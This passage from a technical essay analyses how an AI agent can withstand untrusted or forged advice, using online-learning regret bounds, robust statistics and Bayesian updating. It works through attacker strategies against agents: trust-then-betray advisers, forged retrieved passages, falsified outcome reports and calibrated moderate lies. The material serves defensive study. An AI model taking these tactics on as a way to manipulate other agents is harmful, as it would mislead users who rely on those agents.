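The learning rate η controls how fast the weights change. At η = 0.03, one error reduces a strategy's weight by about 3% before rescaling. A designer can favour one strategy from the start by using unequal starting weights, as in the version of Hedge in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022).

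After T tasks, the expected regret to strategy i is at most

**ln(1/w_i)/η + ηT/8.**

*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a version of the proof, which is short. If the weights are not rescaled, they shrink over time. When the agent's expected loss on a task is h, the total weight is multiplied by at most e^(−ηh + η²/8), by Hoeffding's lemma. After T tasks with a total expected loss of H, the total weight is therefore at most e^(−ηH + η²T/8). It is also at least strategy i's remaining weight, w_i e^(−ηL), where L is that strategy's total loss. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the bound.

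The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from. The adviser may be an adversary that has seen all past choices and uses them to plan each lie, as long as it cannot predict the next random choice.

Suppose "follow the adviser" starts with a weight of 0.99 and "ignore the adviser" with 0.01, and let T = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The first term of the bound is 0.3 for following and 153.5 for ignoring, and the second term is 37.5 for both. The regret is therefore at most about 38 relative to following and 191 relative to ignoring, or 0.4% and 1.9% of the tasks.

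For the agent that is right 70% of the time on its own, Hedge guarantees an expected accuracy of at least 99.6% with a perfect adviser and at least 68.1% with an adviser who is always wrong. If the agent instead followed the adviser at random 99% of the time, without learning, its expected accuracy would be 99.7% with the perfect adviser and 0.7% with the one who is always wrong.

However, the guarantee is useful only over many tasks. An adviser who lies from the first day keeps more than half the weight for about 220 tasks, and over the first 150 tasks the bound on regret relative to ignoring the adviser exceeds the number of tasks, so it provides no protection.

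### The frontier with full feedback

Hedge is not quite the best possible method. *The Pareto Regret Frontier* (Koolen, 2013) works out exactly which pairs of guarantees a method can achieve with two strategies. At T = 10,000, a designer could lower Hedge's guarantee of 38 to just over 1 without raising the other guarantee of 191, or keep the 38 and lower the 191 to about 42. With equal starting weights and the best η, both of Hedge's guarantees are about 59, but another method could bring both down to 40.

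Near either end of the frontier, allowing slightly more of one regret greatly reduces the other. A method with guaranteed zero regret to following must always follow the advice, since any deviation could be a mistake, and its regret to ignoring can then reach 10,000. Allowing a regret to following of just one task lowers that maximum to about 195.

The frontier is symmetric, so a cautious designer can instead favour ignoring the advice. The 70% agent would then score at least 98% with a perfect adviser, and no adviser could make it fail more than one extra task in 10,000 compared with its baseline. These guarantees are much stronger than any in the one-shot problems.

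Hedge misses the frontier partly because its weights depend only on how far one strategy leads the other. If following and ignoring the advice take turns at being right, Hedge raises the weight of whichever was right last, just before it goes wrong. With equal starting weights and the best η, Hedge gets about 29 fewer tasks right over 10,000 than either strategy, and the two strategies finish level. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008), in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, proved that for every method whose weights depend only on this lead, regret to the better of the two strategies multiplied by regret to their average is at least of order T in the worst case.

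Their Phased Aggression algorithm gets around the limit. It puts nearly all its weight on a fixed baseline and a small share on a learning method such as Hedge. Each time the best strategy outperforms the baseline by enough, the algorithm doubles that share and restarts the learning method. Its regret to the baseline never exceeds 1. If the baseline is ignoring the advice and the learning method is Hedge, its regret to following the advice stays below roughly 800 at T = 10,000. That is worse than Koolen's 195, but Phased Aggression can handle any number of advisers.

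### Seeing only the outcome of the chosen action

Hedge needs the loss of both strategies after every task, but an agent often sees only the loss of the one it followed. If it merges the pull request the adviser recommended and this turns out to be a mistake, it still doesn't know whether its own choice would have been right. It can only test its own judgement by using it, and each use increases its expected loss if the adviser is better.

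The usual fix is to divide each observed loss by the probability with which the agent chose that strategy. The resulting estimates are correct on average but very noisy, because a loss on a strategy chosen 1% of the time is multiplied by 100. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives a general bound for this method, which for two strategies is ln(1/w_i)/η + ηT. With the same starting weights as before and η lowered to 0.0037, the bounds are about 40 relative to following the advice and 1,280 relative to ignoring it, compared with 38 and 191 under full feedback.

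A cleverer method would not help much. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proved that if the regret to a favoured option over T tasks is at most B, the regret to some other option must be at least of order TK/B, where K is the number of options. A rough argument shows why when the two options are following the adviser, which is favoured, and using the agent's own judgement. Suppose the agent's judgement is worse than the adviser's by a margin Δ per task. An agent limited to a regret of B can try its own judgement about B/Δ times. Telling which option is better takes about 1/Δ² tries, so the agent cannot detect a margin smaller than 1/B in either direction. If its own judgement is better by that margin, following the adviser for T tasks gives a regret of T/B.

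The table compares the two frontiers for two strategies and 10,000 tasks. The last column, T/B capped at T, shows only orders of magnitude because the constants in Lattimore's theorem are large.

| Regret allowed to following | Lowest possible regret to ignoring, both outcomes seen | Rough regret to ignoring, only the chosen outcome seen |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 250 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 195 | 10,000 |
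| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Lattimore called these results "elegant, but disappointing". *Causal Bandits* (2024) studies a related problem, with learners that have one guarantee for benign environments and another for the worst case. A pair of guarantees is also achievable there, up to logarithmic factors, if their product is at least the number of actions times T.

Many tasks for agents fall between the two kinds of feedback. If there are two possible answers and one is right, the outcome of either reveals both. If exactly one of four pull requests is right, a success reveals that the others are wrong, while a failure leaves three candidates. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2013), in *From Bandits to Experts*, showed that the achievable regret in such cases depends on which choices reveal the outcomes of which others. A designer can sometimes change this. For example, an agent that runs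 both its own patch and the recommended one through the same tests has full feedback. This takes more computing time, but the table suggests that it is usually worthwhile.

### An adviser who builds trust and then betrays it

Hedge's guarantee covers an adviser who behaves well for years and then turns, but the protection is limited. Suppose the adviser is right on the first 5,000 tasks and wrong on the next 5,000. In the first half, following the adviser gets 1,500 more tasks right than the agent's own judgement would. The weights don't shift towards the agent's own judgement until that lead is gone, so the agent still follows the adviser more often than not for about 2,360 tasks after the adviser turns. Its accuracy in the second half is about 37%.

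Over the whole run, the model makes about 3,150 errors, roughly 150 more than the 3,000 it would have made by ignoring the adviser, so the bound of 191 holds. The adviser can do only slightly more harm than the good it has already done. This limits an attacker, but it does little to protect the user if the first 5,000 tasks were trivial to them and the rest were not.

Gradually forgetting past performance helps an agent react when an adviser turns bad. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) adds a small fixed share of the total weight back to every strategy after each round, so that no strategy's weight falls to almost nothing. This gives a guarantee for any stretch of rounds as well as for the whole run. If the agent above redistributes a thousandth of the total weight equally after each task, it needs only about 120 bad tasks to turn against the traitor. However,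 it also keeps using its own judgement about 5% of the time while the adviser is perfect, which lowers its accuracy by 1.6 points. The tradeoff between consistency and robustness therefore returns, but it is much milder than in the one-shot case.

Unequal stakes are a more serious problem because the theorem assumes that every loss lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent faces 9,999 ordinary tasks with a stake of 1 each, then a payment with a stake of 10,000. An adviser who is honest about the ordinary tasks saves the agent about 3,000, but a lie about the payment loses it 10,000. If the agent would have handled the payment correctly alone, it ends up about 7,000 worse off than if it had never listened to the adviser.

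Some variants of Hedge allow stakes to differ from round to round. The analysis in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) leads to a bound that grows with the square root of the sum of the squared stakes. In the example, this root is about 10,000, almost all of it from the payment. It would be 100 if every stake were 1.

No method of learning from past outcomes can close this gap. Before the last task, an honest adviser and one that waits until then to betray the agent have identical records, so the record adds nothing to the total variation distance in the two-world inequality. The payment is therefore a one-shot problem. An agent that sees the stakes in advance can ignore the adviser on that task, but it then gives up good advice where it would be most valuable.

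### The fit to language models

These theorems suit language models better than the ski-rental results in one respect. They need no measure of error in the advice, only a bounded loss for each strategy after the task, so the advice can be free-form text. A developer could wrap Hedge around any model by running it once with the adviser's message and once without, then using the weights to choose between the two answers. The run without the message has to be separate, because a model told to disregard a message it has read may still be influenced by it. The regret bound would then compare the agent with a baseline that the advice had affected. The theorems also don't show that a model that reads a record of past advice in its context will weigh it as Hedge would.

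The agent can handle late outcomes by rotating copies of Hedge. If each result arrives ten tasks late, eleven copies are enough for each to have its last result before its next turn. With equal starting weights, this weakens the total guarantee from 59 to about 195.

The proved limits do not cover outcomes that never arrive. If nobody discovers the security hole, the agent keeps its starting weights unless it can judge the adviser without outcomes, as a harness in one later experiment tries to do. Unseen harm that the agent records as success is worse. A competent attacker will aim for this by giving advice that passes every test and fails a year later.

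Reports of outcomes may also be untrusted text. Each falsified outcome can shift Hedge's comparison of the two strategies by at most 2, so an attacker who falsifies 100 results out of 10,000 adds at most 200 to the regret. That is tolerable, but if the falsified share stays fixed, the damage grows in proportion to the number of tasks, T. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose feedback an adversary corrupts at random times, and its guarantees also contain a term proportional to T. An adversary that can choose which outcomes to falsify can pick the few that carry all the information about a rare kind of task, and the learner cannot learn to handle that kind at all.

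Regret bounds can miss irreversible harm because regret compares the agent's losses with what another strategy would have lost on the tasks *as they actually occurred*. Suppose bad advice on the third day leads the agent to hand over a password, and the attacker sabotages every later task. From the fourth day on, ignoring the adviser would have failed just as badly, so the agent's regret stays small even though all those tasks fail. The bound still holds, but it doesn't count the losses the agent would have avoided by keeping the password secret.

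Finally, the agent has to know that it is dealing with the same adviser. If the agent starts with a weight of 0.99 on following advice, a liar can do about 130 tasks' worth of harm in 220 tasks and then come back under a new name. Starting every new adviser at 0.01 reduces the harm from a constant liar to about a third of a task per name. But a new adviser whose advice is always good then has to give about 510 pieces of it before the agent follows it half the time, and most web pages an agent reads give advice only once.

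## Proved limits when a fraction of the data is corrupted

An agent can't judge a web page by its track record if the page gives advice only once, but it can often fetch twenty pages on the same question and compare them. Statisticians have worked out limits on how much harm a few forgers can do when most of the writers are honest and wrote independently.

Their standard model comes from a 1964 paper by the Swiss statistician Peter Huber. Each report comes from an honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so the reports as a whole follow

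**(1 − ε)P + εQ.**

An adversary who knows P and the estimation method chooses Q. The contamination fraction ε limits how many reports the adversary writes, but not their content. The model of corrupted guidance in online problems has the same structure, with β in place of ε. Robustness here means limiting the worst result that any Q can cause at a given ε, which is a weaker requirement than withstanding any advice at all.

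### Mean, median and Huber's estimator

Suppose an agent wants to know the average price of a certain roof repair and collects reports from people who have paid for one. Honest reports follow a normal distribution around the true average of $10,000, with a standard deviation of $1,000.

When every report is honest, the mean is the most accurate estimate. The median, or middle value, needs about 157 reports to match the accuracy of the mean of 100 reports. Its efficiency is therefore 2/π, or about 64%, which follows from a formula in Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* (2025). But a single false report can move the mean by any amount. For example, one false report of $1 million among 100 raises it by about $9,900.

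The median is much harder to move. A forger who wants to raise it can do no better than to put every forged report above it. The new median lies b standard deviations above the truth, at the point where the honest reports below it make up half of all reports:

(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, so b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

Here Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below b. At ε = 0.1, five ninths of the honest reports must lie below the new median, so the median is 0.14 standard deviations, or $140, too high. At ε = 0.4, the share is five sixths and the error is about $970.

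A forged report does the same damage however far above the median it lies, so one of $10,500 is as harmful as one of $1 million. A filter that discards extreme values therefore will not stop a forger who knows about it. Loh adds that even crude outliers can escape such a filter if there are several, because they mask one another.

Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. Each report in effect pulls the estimate towards itself, and the estimate settles where the pulls balance. In the mean, the pull grows with distance, so one remote report can outweigh a hundred others. In the median, every report pulls equally hard. In Huber's estimator, the pull grows up to a distance of k standard deviations and stays constant beyond that. A very large k gives the mean and a k near zero gives the median, so k works as a trust parameter, with larger values meaning more trust.

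Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, give an equation for the worst shift at any k. Solving it for large samples of normal data gives these figures, with shifts in standard deviations:

| Estimator | Efficiency on clean data | Worst shift at ε = 0.1 | Worst shift at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 64% | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| Huber, k = 0.5 | 79% | 0.15 | 1.01 |
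| Huber, k = 1 | 90% | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 95% | 0.18 | 1.25 |
| Huber, k = 2 | 99% | 0.23 | 1.55 |
| Mean | 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

This tradeoff is much milder than the one in ski rental. At ε = 0.1, moving from the median to k = 1 raises the efficiency from 64% to 90% and adds only about $20 to the worst shift. Only the last percentage point or so of efficiency adds a lot to the worst shift.

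The statistician Frank Hampel proved that for very small ε, no estimator in a broad class has a higher clean efficiency than these at the same sensitivity to a forged report. For larger ε, Fraiman and colleagues looked for the estimator with the smallest guaranteed margin of error and found that Huber's estimator with a suitable k is almost indistinguishable from the best one.

The best k depends on the number of reports and on ε, which an agent rarely knows. At ε = 0.1 and a 95% guarantee, the best k is 0.79 for 20 reports and 0.34 for 500. As reports accumulate, the random error in honest reports averages out, so efficiency matters less, but the shift caused by forged reports does not shrink.

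### An error that more data cannot remove

No estimator has a smaller worst-case shift than the median. Suppose the true average is either $10,000 or $10,279, and forgers write a tenth of the reports. They can write mostly high reports in the first case and mostly low ones in the second, in proportions that give the agent the same distribution of reports either way. Any estimate it gives is then off by at least $140 in one of the two cases, even with a million reports.

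This is the two-world inequality with TV = 0. Forgers who control a share ε of the data can hide the difference between two honest distributions whenever the TV between the two is at most ε/(1 − ε). For two normal distributions with means d standard deviations apart, the TV is 2Φ(d/2) − 1. When this equals ε/(1 − ε), d/2 is the median's worst shift, so the median attains the limit.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, extended the argument to other families of distributions and to several unknowns at once. For p averages and n reports, they proved that the smallest squared error any method can guarantee is of the order of

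**max(p/n, ε²).**

The first term is the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more data arrive. The second is the floor, which becomes the larger term once the number of forged reports reaches roughly √(np). With 10,000 reports of a single price, that is about 100 forgeries, which can shift the median by at most $13, about the same as its standard error. With 20 reports, two forgeries can shift the median by about $140, but its standard error is about $280, so variation among the honest reports is the larger source of error.

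Collecting more data can make the agent's reported confidence less reliable when some of the data is corrupted. Fraiman and colleagues simulated samples in which 10% of the points lay four standard deviations above the true average, and calculated standard 95% confidence intervals from Huber's estimator with k = 1.345. The intervals contained the true average 91% of the time with 20 points, 67% with 100 and only 39% with 200, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

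Forgers can do more damage when each report contains many figures. Suppose each report lists 100 prices that vary independently, and the agent takes the median of each price. At ε = 0.1, the forgers can shift each median by 0.14 standard deviations, which adds up to a distance of 1.4 from the true list. The Tukey median, a version of the median for many dimensions, avoids this accumulation. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) quotes a formula that gives its worst shift at ε = 0.1 as 0.28 for any number of dimensions above one. However, the Tukey median breaks down when forgers write a third of the reports, and it is hard to compute in high dimensions.

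The unavoidable error can be much larger than order ε if the uncorrupted data contain more extreme values than normally distributed data would. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies a system that learns by trial and error from rewards that may be extreme even when uncorrupted. In this setting, corrupted rewards cause an unavoidable error of order √ε, so corrupting 1% of the rewards can cause an error of order 10%.

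### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is 0 for the mean and one half for the median. Loh notes that one half is the maximum for any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the reports when they all shift equally. If nine of twenty reports are forged, the median stays within the range of the honest ones, but if ten are forged, the forgers can move it anywhere.

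With normal data, the median holds up well until the forged share ε is just below one half. Forged data can shift it by at most about $2,060 at ε = 0.49 and $2,880 at ε = 0.499. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) proves a similar bound for finite samples, in which the error grows only with the square root of a logarithm as ε nears one half.

But this depends on honest reports rarely being extreme. At ε = 0.49, forgers can raise the median to about the 98th percentile of the honest reports. If 5% of honest customers had luxury roofs and paid $50,000, forgers could push the median to $50,000.

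Since ε is a probability, a small sample can also contain a forged majority even when ε is well below one half. If each of twenty reports has a 40% chance of being forged, ten or more will be forged about 24% of the time.

No method can guarantee a single good answer when half or more of the data is corrupted. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant explain this by symmetry in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). If half the reports cluster around $10,000 and the other half form an identically shaped cluster around $20,000, nothing in the reports shows which cluster is honest.

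### A short list and a small trusted sample

Charikar and colleagues argue that such symmetries may be the main obstacle, in which case the agent can still narrow the answer down to a few candidates. Their approach, *list-decodable learning*, returns a short list of estimates and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth, even if most of the data are false.

The method works because forged reports that resemble the honest ones can bias the answer only slightly, while those that differ a lot form their own clusters, which the method can separate out. If only 20% of the reports are honest, forgers have enough reports to make four false clusters of the same size, so its list of possible answers needs at least five entries.

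Charikar and colleagues give an efficient method for the case where a fraction α of the reports is honest. It returns a list of estimates whose length grows only as a power of 1/α, regardless of the number of reports. The best estimate on the list has an error of about 1/√α standard deviations, up to constant and logarithmic factors. At α = 0.2, that is 2.2 standard deviations times those factors.

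A learner can then use a few verified reports to pick an entry from the list. Choosing among m candidates takes about log m verified reports, far fewer than it might take to estimate the answer from verified reports alone. The paper calls this setting the *semi-verified model*.

For example, suppose the agent has 100 reports in five clusters of 20, centred on $5,000, $10,000, $15,000, $20,000 and $25,000, and only the $10,000 cluster is honest. The agent telephones a roofer the user trusts, who quotes a price drawn from the same distribution as the honest reports. The cluster nearest the quote is the honest one about 99% of the time. The mean of the 20 honest reports has a standard error of about $220, compared with $1,000 for the quote alone.

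A clever forger will put the false clusters closer to the true one. Suppose they are at $8,500 and $11,500, and the agent can still tell the clusters apart. The trusted quote now leads the agent to a false cluster 45% of the time, and the average error, including the scatter within the chosen cluster, is about $780. Using the quote alone would give an average error of about $800, so the untrusted reports barely help. More trusted quotes would help, since the average of four varies half as much as a single quote.

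If the clusters overlap so much that the agent can't separate them, the list becomes inaccurate. A trusted sample can't correct this, because it only helps the agent choose among the entries already in the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies this as the weakness of earlier methods. Their lists had low accuracy, so the final answer had a large error even when trusted data was used to choose it.

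### Twenty passages in a prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation sometimes fits Huber's model well. If a search returns twenty passages by independent authors and two of them are forged, ε is about 0.1, and the floor applies to a language model just as it does to a formula. The language model can get below this floor only by using other information, such as knowledge from training that makes one of the two worlds less likely.

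The error that no method can rule out is proportional to the spread of the honest answers. If every honest source gives the same year for a treaty, a forged minority can't move the median. Forgers can shift the answer further on questions where honest people disagree, such as what a repair should cost or how fast a market will grow.

The guarantees for the median don't automatically hold for a language model, because nothing in the proofs shows that a model reading twenty passages weighs them as a median would. One forged passage might persuade it to disregard the other nineteen. A designer could instead have the model extract a price from each passage separately and let ordinary code take the median. A hostile passage could then corrupt only its own entry. (Later experiments test a related method, voting over retrieved passages.)

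These limits don't apply to a single message from a single adviser, because there is nothing to compare it with. The statistical protection comes entirely from having many independent sources. If each message independently has a 10% chance of being forged, an agent with one message has a 10% chance of relying on a forgery. With five messages, the chance that most are forged is 0.9%, and with twenty, the chance that at least half are forged is less than 1 in 100,000. The refund email is an example of the single-message case.

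Pages that copy one another are not independent. Suppose the twenty pages draw on four original sources, and eleven of them repeat the same one. A forger who controls that source controls a quarter of the sources but 55% of the pages, enough to move the median anywhere. Even if the source is honest, eleven copies of its figure are no more accurate than one. An agent should therefore count sources instead of pages, which requires knowing each text's provenance (where it came from and who vouches for it).

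In the model, ε is also fixed in advance, but an attacker who can influence the search results sets it. Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents contains 20 about roof repairs in a certain town. An attacker who adds 20 forged ones controls only 0.2% of the collection but half of the relevant documents. If the forgeries also match the wording of the user's question better, they may fill all 20 places in the search results.

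Chen, Koehler and colleagues prove limits of this kind for learners that predict an outcome from known features. If the adversary can change only the outcomes, and only on randomly chosen examples, the unavoidable error is proportional to the scatter in the honest outcomes. If it can also change the features, it can concentrate its forgeries on a rare kind of case until they are as numerous as the honest examples of that kind. The error on those cases then depends on the full range of possible outcomes, however small the scatter.

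Letting the adversary choose which examples to corrupt sometimes makes little difference. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, study learners that sort cases into two classes. They compare an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who sees them all and picks which to corrupt. For learners that must cope with any distribution of examples, the two adversaries are essentially equivalent, because an efficient method that withstands the first can be turned into one that withstands the second with a modest loss of accuracy.

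When the distribution is known and fixed, however, the gap between randomly placed and adversarially placed corruption can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient learner can solve some problems with a given share of the data corrupted at random positions, but no efficient learner can reach 51% accuracy on them if an adversary chooses where to place a thousandth as much corruption. A robustness test that replaces random passages may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles an attacker who chooses which passages to replace.

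## Bayesian updating on reports that may be false

The median weights every report equally, whoever wrote it. A Bayesian agent also considers who might have written a report and why. It starts with a probability for each possibility, including that the writer is lying, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as reports arrive. Such an agent seems to escape the tradeoff, because by a well-known theorem it never expects to do worse by using a report than by ignoring it.

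### The value of free information

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. Ramsey (1990) had already proved much the same result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published sixty years after his death. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof, which needs only one inequality.

Suppose an agent has to choose an act and can first make an observation at no cost. For each act j and possible observation k, let f(j, k) be the part of the act's expected value that comes from cases in which the agent would observe k. An agent that doesn't look has to pick one act for all cases, while an agent that looks can pick the best act for each observation. Looking is at least as good because

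**Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k).**

The inequality holds because an agent that looks can still choose the same act whatever it observes. Looking is strictly better if the observation might change the agent's choice.

This doesn't contradict the two-world inequality, because the theorem concerns an average over honest and hostile advisers, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. If the agent from the pull-request example believes the adviser is honest with probability 0.9, it follows the advice and expects to be right 90% of the time. If the adviser is actually honest only 20% of the time, the agent is right 20% of the time, compared with 70% if it had decided alone.

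*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. One presupposition is that looking has no effect on how well the available acts turn out. An email that alerts its sender when someone opens it breaks this condition. Another is that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best act, which a successful prompt injection prevents. (Language models are imperfect Bayesians even without an attack: Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, report that even a model trained to copy an ideal Bayesian's flight recommendations matched them only 84% of the time, and Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, found shifts towards users' opinions beyond what the evidence justified.)

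The agent also needs a definite probability that the source is honest. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules.

An agent is offered a bet on a parcel that has a 50% chance of arriving on time. It wins $12 if the parcel is on time and loses $10 if it is late, so the bet is worth $1 on average. An adviser who knows the answer then says "on time" or "late", but the adviser may be lying, and the agent treats every probability of honesty from 0 to 1 as possible. After either message, the chance that the parcel is on time could be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent judges bets by the worst of these probabilities, it will turn the bet down whatever it hears, which leaves it $1 worse off on average than if the adviser had said nothing.

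Free information harms an agent with definite probabilities when those probabilities are wrong. They may have been wrong from the start, or the source may have changed its behaviour in response to them.

### A source that is sometimes corrupt

Suppose a source reports whether a claim is true, and an honest source is right 95% of the time. An honest source is then 19 times as likely to say "yes" if the claim is true as if it is false, so an agent that assumes the source is honest multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 19 when it hears "yes".

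Now suppose the source is corrupt with probability 0.1, and a corrupt source always says "yes". The chance of a "yes" is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955 if the claim is true and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145 if it is false. A careful agent that hears "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.955 / 0.145, or about 6.6.

Repetition helps surprisingly little. Assume that an honest source checks the claim afresh each time, with independent errors, and that a corrupt source stays corrupt. After n reports of "yes" and none of "no", the careful agent's factor is

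**(0.9 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.1).**

The numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least 0.1, so the factor cannot exceed 10, which is 1/ε, where ε is the probability of corruption. If a claim starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, this source can never raise the odds above 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

| Reports of "yes" | Naive factor | Naive probability | Careful factor | Careful probability |
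|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 50% | 6.6 | 26% |
| 2 | 361 | 95% | 8.9 | 32% |
| 3 | 6,859 | 99.7% | 8.7 | 31% |
| 10 | 6 trillion | almost 100% | 6.4 | 25% |
| 50 | 19⁵⁰ | almost 100% | 1.7 | 8% |

The careful factor falls after the second report because an honest source makes a mistake about one time in twenty. Fifty checks without a single "no" would therefore be odd, and it is more likely that nobody is checking.

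Suppose the naive agent hears two reports on each such claim and accepts the claim if both are "yes". It expects to be right 99.3% of the time but is right only 89.8% of the time, which is worse than the 95% it would get by ignoring the reports and rejecting all these claims. The careful agent is also right 95% of the time. This source can never persuade it that a claim is more likely true than false, so it rejects all the claims, including the true ones.

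Additional sources would help the model more than additional reports from the same source. If three sources each have an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, a "yes" from all three multiplies the odds of the claim by 286, raising its probability from 5% to 94%.

A single source is also useful for less surprising claims. If a claim has a prior probability of 30%, one "yes" raises it to 74%. An agent that believes the source's report on every such claim is right with probability 0.95 − 0.65ε, where ε is now the true rate of corruption. At ε = 0.1 that is 88.5%, compared with 70% for an agent that ignores the source and rejects every claim. But if the source is always corrupt, the agent that believes it is right only 30% of the time.

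Listening to the source is worthwhile only if ε, the rate of corruption, is below about 38%. An agent that assumes a higher rate will ignore the source, so the assumed rate works as a trust parameter, like λ in the ski-rental problem.

The agent also has to guess how a corrupt source behaves. In this model a corrupt source never says "no", so a "no" can only come from an honest source and divides the odds by 19. An attacker who learns of this assumption can exploit it by sending nine "yes" reports and one "no". The agent takes the "no" as proof that the source is honest, counts all ten reports in full, and multiplies the odds by 19⁸, or about 17 billion.

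A more cautious agent assumes that a corrupt source imitates an honest one reporting on a true claim, including the honest source's occasional mistakes. Repeated reports of "yes" then push the factor towards 10 but never beyond it, even with an occasional "no" among them. The cap of 1/ε holds for any message that a corrupt source is at least as likely to send as an honest source would be if the claim were true.

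Nobody can estimate with much accuracy how likely a hostile writer was to produce a particular paragraph of free-form text. A designer could avoid needing this estimate by applying the cap directly. Software outside the model would track the odds on each claim and prevent any single source from multiplying them by more than 1/ε, however persuasive its text. The designer would still have to choose ε and decide which messages share a source.

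### Discounting wild claims

A numerical report can be slightly or absurdly wrong, and an agent can take into account how wrong it seems. In the roof repair example, the agent might estimate the price at $10,000, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of $1,000. If an adviser gives another price and the agent assumes that the adviser's error follows the same distribution, Bayes' rule puts the new estimate halfway between the two prices.

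That is sensible for an advised price of $11,000. For $50,000 it gives an estimate of $30,000, which would mean that the agent and the adviser had both missed the true price by 20 standard deviations. It does so because, under a normal distribution, two errors of 20 standard deviations are far more probable than one error of 40.

A heavy-tailed distribution gives large errors much more probability than a normal distribution does. In the 1970s the statisticians Philip Dawid and Anthony O'Hagan worked out conditions under which a Bayesian who models errors this way will disregard a source that conflicts too sharply with everything else. Gagnon (2021) explains that heavy tails have become the usual way to keep expert opinion that conflicts with the data from skewing an analysis.

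The table compares the normal model with one in which the adviser's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed choice. Half of the adviser's errors fall within the same range under both models.

| Advised price | New estimate, normal model | New estimate, Cauchy model |
|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | $10,500 | $10,570 |
| $12,000 | $11,000 | $10,910 |
| $13,000 | $11,500 | $10,870 |
| $15,000 | $12,500 | $10,460 |
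| $50,000 | $30,000 | $10,050 |

Under the Cauchy model, the agent trusts a nearby price slightly more than before and almost ignores a distant one. An attacker who knows the model will therefore tell a moderate lie. The most damaging price is about $12,400, which raises the estimate by about $940.

The protection depends on which error has the heavier tail. If the agent assigned the Cauchy distribution to its own error and the normal distribution to the adviser's, an advised price of $50,000 would move its estimate to $49,950. By giving the adviser's error the heavier tail, the agent in effect assumes beforehand that any serious disagreement is due to the adviser's error.

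*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) revisits a famous exercise in predicting the 1970 batting averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 turns at bat. A player's own early average is a noisy estimate, and the group average of 0.265 serves as advice. The standard method, which uses normal distributions, moves every player's estimate the same proportion of the way towards the group average. It predicted 0.290 for Roberto Clemente, who had started at 0.400 and hit 0.346 over the rest of the season. Frank Robinson started almost as well, at 0.378, but then hit 0.298, much closer to the group average than to his early one, so discarding the advice entirely would have been a mistake for him.

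Heavy-tailed models keep estimates closer to the group for ordinary players and closer to the individual record for exceptional ones. Pericchi and Perez found that sensible versions of these models had a smaller squared error than the standard method.

The mathematics covers much simpler cases than a language model reading a page. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs for models with one unknown quantity and for some with many, and conclude that these "do not begin to address" the complexity of the models that statisticians routinely use. Robust Bayesians have also studied doubtful priors more generally. In 1986, James Berger and Mark Berliner applied Huber's mixture to the prior, allowing a share ε of it to be almost anything, and examined how much the conclusions could change.

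### A cap on the worst case

A designer can also cap the harm directly. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, start from the lowest worst-case risk that any procedure can guarantee, where risk means the average loss for a given true state of the world. Among procedures whose worst-case risk exceeds this minimum by no more than a fixed amount, they pick the one with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from past experience. This amounts to finding the best consistency for a given level of robustness, a pair of measures that computer scientists introduced for algorithms with predictions in 2018.

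Efron and Morris suggested simple rules of this kind in 1971. For the roof repair, the agent moves its estimate halfway to the advised price, but never by more than a set limit. The table gives the average squared error as a multiple of what it would be with no advice. The middle column assumes that the adviser's errors are normal with a standard deviation of $1,000, as the agent supposes. The last column allows any advised price, provided the adviser sets it without knowing the error in the agent's own estimate.

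| Largest permitted move | Squared error if the adviser is as good as assumed | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $100 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| $300 | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| $500 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
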